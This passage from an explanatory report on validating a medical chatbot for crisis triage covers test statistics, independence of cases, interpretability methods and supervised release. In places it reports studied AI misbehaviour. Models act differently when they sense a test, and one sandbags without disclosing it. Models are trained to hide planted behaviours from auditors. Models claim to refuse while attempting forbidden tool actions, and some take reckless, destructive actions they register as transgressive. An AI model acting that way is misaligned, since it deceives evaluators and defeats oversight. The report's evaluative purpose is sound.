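(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The requirement then rises by more than half.

| Misses in the test | Emergencies needed to show a miss rate below 2% | Emergencies needed to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 236 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 313 | about 6,290 |

The middle column matches the 98% sensitivity in the illustrative sign-off. Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 2,995 cases, see one miss and continue to 4,740, they have given the assistant a second chance to pass, and their confidence falls to about 92%.

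An imperfect judge also raises the number of test cases needed. If an automated judge misses a fifth of the failures, a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 looks like 0.8 in 1,000, and a clean run needs about 3,740 cases instead of 2,995. Missing a fifth is realistic for the judges that Bentley and colleagues tried. This correction works only if the judge misses failures at random. If it always misses one kind, such as a reply that omits a step toward help, more cases won't reveal it.

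Whether a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends partly on the size of the service. If OpenAI's estimate of how many users are in danger applies, a service with 100,000 weekly users would miss one such person about every seven weeks. ChatGPT Health, which has far more users, would miss at least 60 a week. With a sensitivity of 98%, it would miss at least 1,200 a week.

### Failure rates too low to test

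In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates which failure rates a test of practical size can certify. Kaur compares a model with a given failure rate to one that fails half as often, and works out how far a perfect score should shift the odds between them. Suppose the test has 520 cases, like one widely used public suite. If the failure rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the worse model gets a perfect score 59% of the time and the better one 77% of the time, so a perfect score hardly helps to tell them apart. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the chances are about 0.5% and 7%, and a perfect score favors the better model by about 14 to 1.

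| Failure rate | Clean cases needed to rule it out with 95% confidence | Clean cases needed to shift the odds 100-fold toward a model with half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The psychiatrist can help decide how large a shift in the odds to require. In Kaur's scheme, the required shift depends on the starting odds and on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Someone who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse needs the 100-fold shift in the last column.

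The largest of the eight public suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 cases. Such suites can certify that a model does something less than 1% of the time, but they are far too small to rule out rare catastrophes. If 100,000 cases is the most anyone can run, a clean result can't double the odds for failure rates below about 1 in 72,000. For those rates, Kaur wants developers to state that clean runs cannot certify the model and to name the other evidence they rely on. The health assistant needs both kinds of claim. A 2% limit on missed emergencies is easy to test, but a service might also want the assistant to reveal a lethal dose less than once in a million conversations, which no realistic test could show.

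Engineers met this problem in aircraft software decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The paper also examines a common workaround, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote. The reliability calculated for the combined system is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that would also take an impractical amount of testing.

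### When 960 responses are not 960 cases

The formulas above also assume independence, which means that the result of one case gives no hint about the result of the next. Few test suites come close to this. For example, in the Mount Sinai study *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with objective findings such as blood tests and one without. They then made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a relative or friend who played down the symptoms, or adding an obstacle such as lack of insurance. The resulting 960 responses are not independent, because a model that underestimates an asthma attack in a white man will probably underestimate the same attack in a black woman.

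The finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated 52% of emergencies comes from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. If they had pooled all six scenarios, the failure rate would have been 17%. Both figures depend mainly on which scenarios the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

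The same problem affects Ramaswamy and colleagues' results on suicide. They tested whether a banner with a crisis line's number appeared in 14 written cases, again with 16 variants each. According to their supplement, all 16 variants gave the same result in 12 of the 14 cases. The 224 responses therefore contain little more information than 14 would.

Some of the conclusions are better supported than others. The banner never appeared in 10 of the 14 cases, which is alarming however the results are counted. The claim that it appeared more reliably for people at lower risk is much weaker, because it rests on a difference of one case. The banner appeared in one of six cases where the patient had a method in mind and in two of six where the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method. The most striking result came from a matched pair of messages about a 27-year-old who had thought about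 taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared 16 times out of 16 for the version without blood tests, but never when the message also included normal blood tests. In another scenario the blood tests had the opposite effect, and the banner appeared 16 times out of 16 with them and 7 times without. A psychiatrist can conclude that clinically irrelevant information can change whether the banner appears, but can't predict when it will do so.

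Statisticians correct for related cases with the design effect. If a suite has m variants of each case, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), then:

effective number of cases = total number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 3,000 conversations, 10 variants per case and ρ = 0.1, the effective number of independent conversations is about 1,580. With ρ = 0.5 it is about 545, and a run with no failures rules out only failure rates above 0.55%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 conversations were independent. Kaur treats this calculation as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the final figure.

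Correcting for test cases that aren't independent can change a conclusion considerably. The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested missed the emergency in 5.5% of their 415 responses to psychiatric emergencies. If those responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 8%. But they came from only 28 written emergencies, and each chatbot was used repeatedly. After allowing for both, the researchers give an interval from 1.8% to 15.9%.

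A suite also loses value once developers have used it to improve the assistant. If they find a failure, retrain the assistant and run the same 2,995 cases again, a perfect score may only mean that the assistant has learned those cases. A retest needs new cases, preferably from someone who hasn't shown them to the developers.

### Sending the same message again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. So the same message can get a good reply in the test and a bad one the next day. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each at various temperatures, and had another model label each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got responses with different labels. For one model, the label of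 a single response matched the majority label of all 20 only 92.5% of the time.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models tested on about 90 prompts. For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures after up to 100 attempts than after three. This is partly because more attempts give a model more chances to fail. If the assistant mishandles a certain message one time in 20, it has a 95% chance of passing one attempt, an 86% chance of passing three and less than a 1% chance of passing 100.

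Sending a thousand different messages once each gives a fair estimate of how often the assistant fails on messages like those, but it can't show whether the assistant handles any particular message safely every time. If a tester has a limited budget, new cases usually add more information about the overall failure rate than repeats do. Repeats are most useful for the few messages that the assistant must never get wrong, such as one from a user who has already taken an overdose.

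The health assistant may answer more consistently than these studies suggest. Larsen's 15 self-harm requests were the most stable category and nearly always got the same label. Weilnhammer and colleagues sent each message to the chatbots twice more at a low temperature and got almost the same urgency ratings. Testers can easily check this by repeating 50 cases 20 times each at the temperature used with patients.

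A test report should also make clear whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which produced at least one response worse than a refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were bad. Readers can therefore calculate what share of the prompts led to a bad response, but not how often a user sending those prompts would receive one.

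### Simulated users and real ones

Passing a test suite puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for conversations like the ones in the suite. Suppose 95% of the test messages state suicidal intent openly and 5% only hint at it, and the assistant misses 0.1% of the open messages and 10% of the hints. It then misses about 0.6% of the test messages overall. If half of the service's suicidal patients only hint at their intent, the assistant will miss about 5% of these patients. Adding test messages in the same proportions would make the 0.6% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 5%.

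Test messages tend to be much clearer than what patients write. The complete messages that Weilnhammer and colleagues used were typically 564 words long, and few people in a crisis write that much. Kaur compared two public suites of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled real messages. The difference is unsurprising because those suites imitate attackers, but it makes a good score on them poor evidence about patients.

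The clearest evidence that real users change the result comes from a randomized study of 1,298 British adults by Bean and colleagues, which Lin summarizes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The researchers gave three chatbots the full text of ten medical scenarios, then had participants describe the same scenarios to a chatbot in their own words.

| | Correct diagnosis | Correct advice on what to do |
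|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| Participant using a chatbot | 34% | 44% |

Participants with a chatbot did no better than those who used a search engine or another source of their choice. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji attributes the drop both to people, who left out information or misread the replies, and to the chatbots, which sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or answered similar descriptions inconsistently. The participants were acting out scenarios, so even this study doesn't show how frightened patients behave.

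The health service can't remove this problem, but it can reduce it by building the suite from the anonymized words of past patients, reporting results separately for open statements, hints and refusals of help, and weighting each result by how common that kind of statement is among its own patients. The psychiatrist can estimate those proportions better than a tester can. If nobody knows the proportions, the worst of the three results is a safer guide than the average.

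### What counts as a correct answer

The score also depends on the form of the answer, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues found when they repeated the ChatGPT Health test on other models. The original prompt required a letter, told the chatbot to rely only on the message, and made it choose even if it would normally ask a question. The researchers got the 50% failure rate for free text with messages rewritten in a patient's style. When they sent the same messages but asked for a single letter, the failure rate was 21%, close to the result with the original prompt.

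The free-text "failures" were less dangerous than they sound. In each one, the judges classified the advice as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", one level less urgent than the correct answer. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The judges had to assign this plan a single letter, and they based it on the main recommendation. A physician considered 20 of 23 sampled free-text answers safe, but only one physician reviewed them and the sample was deliberately difficult.

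An earlier version of the same paper concluded that letting patients write naturally restored the models' performance. When the researchers ran the original cases instead of their own, natural wording with free-text answers did slightly worse overall than the original prompt, so they withdrew the general claim. Their results still show that format can raise or lower the score. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results don't show that it is safe. Newer chatbots also underestimate urgency on other tests. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

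Testers should use the format patients will see, which for the health assistant means free text over several messages. The psychiatrist then has to decide how to score conditional advice. Many psychiatrists would fail "Call the crisis line if you feel unsafe" because it leaves a suicidal person to judge their own danger, whereas "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" gives a patient with diabetes something to measure.

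The definition of failure can matter more than the choice of model. Broadwater estimated that the open model GPT-OSS-20B would produce about 1,260 failures per 100,000 responses if only harmful content counted, and about 7,820 if incoherent text and failures to refuse counted too. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT underestimated urgency in 10% of its responses, but only 12 of its 30 crisis responses were complete, and a developer could truthfully advertise either result.

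### Words and actions

Some assistants can also act through tool calls, which are instructions to other software, for example to open a patient's record or page a clinician. A test that checks only the assistant's text can miss these actions. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly titled paper on specifications, Cartagena and Teixeira gave six leading models access to simulated tools and tried to trick them into using the tools for forbidden purposes. Even when the models had explicit safety instructions, there were 219 cases in which a model refused in its text but attempted the forbidden action anyway.

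Those were deliberate attacks, so the figure doesn't predict how often an assistant would do this with patients. The lesson is to check the action log as well as the conversation. If the health assistant can page the clinician on call, a reply such as "I've asked someone to contact you" should pass only if the log shows that the page was sent.

### Behavior that depends on the test

A model may also behave differently with patients than it does in a test, although testers assume that it won't. Models can sometimes infer from a message that they are being tested, and their behavior can change when they do. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a model can do worse work, without disclosing it, on tasks it appears to object to.

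Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal account of why this limits what testers can infer. Let θ stand for a model's disposition, meaning whatever determines its behavior in every possible conversation. The probability that the model gives reply a is:

π_θ(a | h, z)

Here h is the conversation so far and z is any clue that the conversation is a test. A test of a model with disposition θ produces results D with probability P_θ(D). Two dispositions θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under the test if P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible D. Nobody can then tell from the results which of the two the model has, however they analyze them.

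Two health assistants might respond differently to people in danger. The first sends them all to human help. The second does so only when the message is long, tidy and complete, as test messages tend to be, and otherwise offers comfort. Both pass every test made of such messages, whether it has 500 cases or 500,000. The second assistant need not be deceptive; it may instead have learned too much from examples that looked like the test. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that followed its rules perfectly when the prompt openly signaled an evaluation, but less reliably when the signal was only implicit.

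Passing a test suite can't exclude a hidden pattern of behaving differently outside the tests, because tests can't separate models that behave identically in them. One could object that this is nearly true by definition and also applies to bridges and drugs, which people approve anyway. But engineers have good reason to think that steel behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present, and nobody has an equally good reason to think this about language models. The argument doesn't show that any particular assistant has such a hidden pattern.

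Testers can reduce the problem by removing the clues. If test messages look exactly like patients' messages and arrive through the same app, the assistant can't tell them apart, and the earlier statistics apply again. This is one advantage of testing on real messages that patients sent in the past. If testers can't remove the clues, they need evidence from inside the model or from its behavior in real use.

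### What to accept and what to ask

A reproducible failure in a behavioral test proves that the assistant can fail in that way, but no number of passes rules that failure out. Comparing replies to matched pairs, such as the same message with and without blood tests, shows how a single change affects the reply. Running the same suite on two versions of the assistant can show which is better, although this takes more cases than people expect. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update halved a 1% failure rate.

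Tests can also put an upper limit on the failure rate, if the claim states its conditions. For the health assistant, a defensible claim might read: "Version 4.2, with the instructions dated March 1, missed none of 300 independently written emergencies from simulated adults. If our patients' messages resemble these, it misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, with 95% confidence." The psychiatrist can judge whether the test messages resemble those of patients, which the statistics don't establish.

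Someone with no engineering training can put these questions to any test report:

1. How many different situations did someone write, and how many of the responses are variants or repeats of the same one?
2. How many failures were there, and what is the highest failure rate that the result doesn't rule out?
3. What counted as a failure, who or what decided, and how many failures does that judge usually miss?
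4. Where did the messages come from, and which of our patients write differently?
5. Did the testers use the finished product, with our instructions, in the form that patients will see?
6. If the assistant can take actions, did anyone check what it did as well as what it wrote?
7. Who set the pass mark, did they set it before seeing the results, and had the developers already used these cases to improve the model?

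## Interpretability findings and explanations

Tests cannot distinguish between two models that behave identically in them, so developers also look inside the model. An interpretability finding is a claim about what happens inside a model, based on its internal activity or structure. Clinicians want such findings because they would like to be able to ask the health assistant for its reasoning, as a psychiatrist does when she doubts a colleague's decision.

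Suppose that, like ChatGPT Health, the assistant leaves out the crisis line's number when the message about taking a lot of pills includes normal blood tests, but not otherwise. If the psychiatrist asks why, the developers could give four very different answers.

### Four kinds of explanation

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | A message and the model's reply | The message with its most influential words marked, here the blood results | Testers delete the marked words and the reply stays the same. |
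| Stated reasons | A request that the model explain its reply | A sentence such as "Your results were reassuring, so I focused on those" | Testers remove the stated reason from the message and the reply stays the same. |
| Probe | The model's internal activity as it reads the message | A score for one property, such as suicide risk | The scores are wrong on new messages that clinicians have labeled. |
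| Feature or circuit tested by intervention | Internal activity, part of which researchers change | The replies before and after the change | The change makes no difference, or an unrelated change has the same effect. |

Highlighting methods estimate how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For an image, the result is a heat map, also called a saliency map. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a heat map shows which area of an image influenced the output, but not which feature of that area did. Some methods are also easy to manipulate. SHAP, a popular method, gives each input a share of the credit for the output. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites work showing that developers can make SHAP credit harmless inputs while the model relies on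 sensitive ones.

A model's stated reasons are generated text, and they may not match what produced the reply. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that reading this text misses any reasoning that never appears in it. Training might make self-reports more accurate. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own answer. The models got better at this, even on kinds of prompt they had not been trained on, but training them to explain their behavior in their own words had mixed results.

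A probe is a small formula that reads one property from the model's internal activity. To build one for suicide risk, researchers run messages that clinicians have labeled through the model and record the activity at one point in the network as a long list of numbers, h. They then choose a weight for each number, w, and a constant, b, so that this score is high for messages that show risk and low for the others:

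score = w · h + b

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deliberately deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe a related study of small open models, in which internal features for medical concepts were active while the models read a case but inactive when they chose a letter as their answer. Similarly, a probe might detect suicide risk in the message with the blood tests even though the assistant leaves out the crisis line.

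Only an intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers often begin with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal activity down into recurring patterns called features. People or other models label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, so the label is a guess. Researchers can then suppress or strengthen the feature and see whether the reply changes. They can also copy part of the activity from one run into another, a method called activation patching. For the health assistant, they could copy activity from the run without blood tests into the run with blood tests. If the reply then includes the crisis line's number, they have found a part of the network that contributes to the omission. A group of connected parts that performs one step of the processing is called a circuit.

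The psychiatrist can easily read a highlighted message or a stated reason, but these are the least reliable of the four. Interventions provide the strongest evidence, but few people outside the field can tell whether researchers did them properly. Even specialists can be wrong, since several explanations may fit the same behavior. Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling explanation fails under close examination.

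### What explanations do for clinicians

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without help, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

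Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the AI added or took away, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have lowered accuracy slightly or undone more than half of the harm. Clinicians who saw the biased model with heat maps still did clearly worse than they had with no AI.

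The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted bones instead of lungs, but a viewer would recognize this as a warning only if they realized that bone density reveals age and that the model should not be diagnosing pneumonia from it.

Other studies of medical images have found that explanations bring small benefits at best. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also had heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. Nicolson and colleagues had ten clinicians estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. The AI's estimates cut their average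 error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations that compared parts of each image with images from the model's training cut it to 14.3 days, but this further drop could easily be chance. The clinicians' confidence rose slightly with the explanations, yet some of them did worse, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would.

Radiologists did better with written explanations in one study, but the explanations may not have caused the improvement. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But GPT-4 was also right more often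 when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%). When the researchers compared only cases where its diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although this comparison leaves out cases where it may have mattered most.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong diagnoses give little support to their conclusion that explained reasoning helps physicians catch GPT-4's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. They followed it 80% of the time with a ranked list of five diagnoses and a short justification for each.

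Some evidence favors explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, includes one in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. It also links over-reliance to very reassuring explanations and to time pressure. All these clinicians were judging individual patients, whereas a psychiatrist approving the health assistant can take a week and ask for more tests. That should help, provided the psychiatrist treats the explanation as something to test.

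### False comfort and clinical safety files

Before most of these trials, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that explanations would disappoint. They accept the goals of earning clinicians' trust, making decisions transparent and reducing bias, but doubt that current explanation methods can achieve them for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. The IDx-DR trial is a good example of the validation they recommend.

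An explanation may also make people believe they understand a black box better when they don't. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call this "ersatz understanding". This matters because some clinics already use heat maps for quality assurance, as Harvard Catalyst reports in *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. It describes a study in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating abnormalities on X-rays. The study covered seven widely used methods and ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School.

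In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025), a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding explanations to the safety documents that England's health service already requires. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, call for a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, and a clinical safety case, which argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Gigiu would add explanations at five checkpoints: when a team identifies hazards, validates the model, evaluates it with clinicians, controls the risks and monitors the product after release.

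Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. SHAP shows that the model relies too much on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The team records this as a hazard, retrains the model and checks that individual explanations now match what doctors would expect. The example shows where a finding would go in the file, but nobody has shown that including such findings helps people catch more hazards.

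The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Ghassemi and colleagues object to relying on explanations for decisions about individual patients. Gigiu treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and would still test performance, bias and safety. In the sepsis example, SHAP is most useful for raising a suspicion that doctors can check by testing the system on septic patients with normal white cell counts. Gigiu's proposal is weaker for language models, because it relies partly on highlighted words and summaries of the model's stated reasoning. If the health assistant's safety file contained only these, the psychiatrist should give them little weight.

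### What the methods add for specialists

Specialists can do more with a model's internals than a clinician can with a heat map. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing experiment in which teams searched a model for an objective the researchers had planted. Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team without access to the data. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the tools rather than the data.

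The experiment also used methods that don't involve looking inside the model. In one, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it learned in training to hide when answering as the assistant.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared such methods on a larger scale. They gave each of 56 versions of an open model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring a country, and trained it not to admit the behavior. An AI agent then investigated each version through ordinary chat and, in most conditions, one extra tool. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

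| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many varied texts | No | 58.0% |
| Having it write users' messages in many situations | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of its replies in many ways | No | 51.6% |
| Adjusting its internal activity toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. Internal tools did raise the average success rate, from 40.2% to 46.9%, for versions that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. The investigator was a small AI model, and human experts might use the tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up the right evidence without the investigator recognizing it, much as clinicians overlooked the highlighted bones.

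Planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, so Karvonen and colleagues studied unexpected behavior in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, an open model called Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed two of the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

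The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools help predict the results of such edits. An AI predictor read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behavior. Three tools for reading internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone. This held for predictors from three companies. The tools usually detected both the edited detail and the behavior, but not the link between them. One tool describes internal activity in words, and its descriptions included an explicit cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

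Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor intervene on the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore evidence against explaining everyday behavior by reading a model's internals, but not against interventions. Other work also favors simple methods. Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, or even random baselines, on practical tasks.

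### Interpretability in Anthropic's release decisions

Anthropic reports interpretability findings in its system cards, the documents that describe how it tested a model before release. The contents list of its card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes sections on monitoring internal activity during training and on features that influence destructive actions. According to an outside summary, *Section 4b*, an automated system sampled conversations from training and flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception were unusually active, at the 99th percentile. It then grouped the flagged conversations and filtered them for worrying behavior. The features only helped to decide which conversations to review, so a mislabeled feature would mostly waste reviewers' time or cause them to miss something.

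Anthropic also uses interventions to study whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. When its researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal patterns associated with recognizing a test, the model became more deceptive. The increase was larger than in earlier models, according to a system card passage quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. An ordinary test, which leaves those patterns intact, would not have produced this result. AllThings.How reports that Anthropic had not fully resolved the finding when it released the model.

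In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". A psychiatrist should be careful with the word "aware", which in a patient would imply much more than a pattern of internal activity. The finding does make it less likely that the model takes these actions simply because it fails to register that they are off limits.

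Ordinary evidence about behavior still matters a lot. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Turning a finding into predictions

Suppose specialists examine the health assistant and find a feature that they label "reassuring medical information". It is active when a message includes normal blood tests, and when they suppress it, the crisis line's number comes back. The psychiatrist can't judge whether they found the right feature, but can judge predictions that follow from the finding:

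1. The specialists restate the finding as a claim about behavior: "Reassuring medical information makes the assistant leave out the crisis line."
2. The psychiatrist writes new messages in pairs that differ in one respect.
3. The specialists predict in writing which pairs will get different replies, without running any of them. Someone who has read the assistant's past conversations but doesn't know about the finding makes predictions too.
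4. An independent party sends each message to the finished product 30 times and counts how often the reply includes the crisis line.
5. The psychiatrist compares both sets of predictions with the results.

Everyone should agree beforehand on what counts as a difference. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having an effect if it changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. They left out the cases in between.

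The pairs should also distinguish the finding from other plausible explanations. For example, the assistant might ignore the danger whenever a message contains any test results, or whenever the message is long. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the psychiatrist replaces the normal blood tests with something else.

| Replacement | If reassurance is the cause | If test results are the cause | If length is the cause |
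|---|---|---|---|
| Equally long test results that are dangerously abnormal | Number returns | Number stays missing | Number stays missing |
| An equally long description of the user's garden | Number returns | Number returns | Number stays missing |
| "My doctor says I'm in great shape" | Number stays missing | Number returns | Number returns |

The psychiatrist's knowledge of patients is valuable here because reassurance can take many forms in a real message, such as "I've been sleeping much better" or "they discharged me from the ward on Friday". The second is a particularly good test because suicide risk is high in the weeks after leaving a psychiatric ward, and an engineer might well have counted the discharge as good news.

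Suppose the psychiatrist writes 20 pairs, each based on a different message, and the specialists get 18 right. Someone tossing a coin would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so the specialists are probably not guessing. But if the person who had only read conversations gets 17 right, the finding has added almost nothing. If that person gets 12, the finding was probably useful, though 20 pairs are too few to be sure.

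Even if the evidence comes from sending messages to the model, a good interpretability finding helps testers choose which of the endless possible variations to try. It can also show that an odd failure with blood tests belongs to a larger group of failures that the test suite should cover. Specialists can sometimes learn these things without access to the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent form and test explanations by editing prompts, for about $1 to $2 per investigation. A health service could do the same with a commercial model whose internals it can't see.

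Checking whether the assistant behaves well only in tests would require access to its internals. Specialists could suppress the internal patterns associated with recognizing a test, then rerun the psychiatrist's simulated emergencies. If the assistant sent 98% of the simulated users to human help before the change but only 75% afterward, its good score may have depended on recognizing the test. Because any interference might make the assistant worse, the specialists would also have to suppress unrelated patterns just as strongly in a separate run and compare the results. If the score stayed at 98% with the test-recognition patterns suppressed, the psychiatrist could be somewhat reassured, though the specialists might have suppressed the wrong patterns.

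### What the psychiatrist still has to trust

An independent party can send messages to almost any product, but interventions require access to the model's weights and internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu note that independent reviewers do not have this access under current regulations, and they want developers to grant it through voluntary agreements. For now, the psychiatrist will usually have to trust the developer's account of its own experiment.

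The psychiatrist also relies on the specialists to report everything they found. They might have examined 50 features and presented only the one with a simple remedy. Testing on new pairs of messages helps rule out a lucky finding, but it can't reveal findings the specialists left out. The psychiatrist should therefore ask what else the specialists looked for, what they found and what they couldn't explain.

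Correct predictions about reassuring information are not evidence about other causes of failure, such as slang or a user who changes the subject. A probe that detects no deception also doesn't prove that there is none, because the model may represent deception in a way the probe wasn't trained to recognize.

A finding applies to one version of the model. As Sengupta and colleagues point out, sparse autoencoders do not reliably find the same features from one training run to the next, so the specialists may have to start again after an update. The psychiatrist can write new pairs on the same pattern and have someone run them on the new version the same day.

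## Supervised release, monitoring and later changes

Before release, testers can only guess how patients will write to the assistant. After release they have the patients' own words, but a mistake can now hurt someone. Supervised release starts with close human review and relaxes it as results come in. It has up to four stages:

- Shadow running, which FDA calls shadow deployment. Patients never see the assistant's replies.
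- Review before action. A clinician approves or corrects every output before it reaches the patient.
- Later review. The output takes effect at once, and a clinician checks every case afterwards.
- Sampled review. A clinician checks some of the cases afterwards.

Each stage takes less of the clinicians' time than the one before and lets more mistakes through.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

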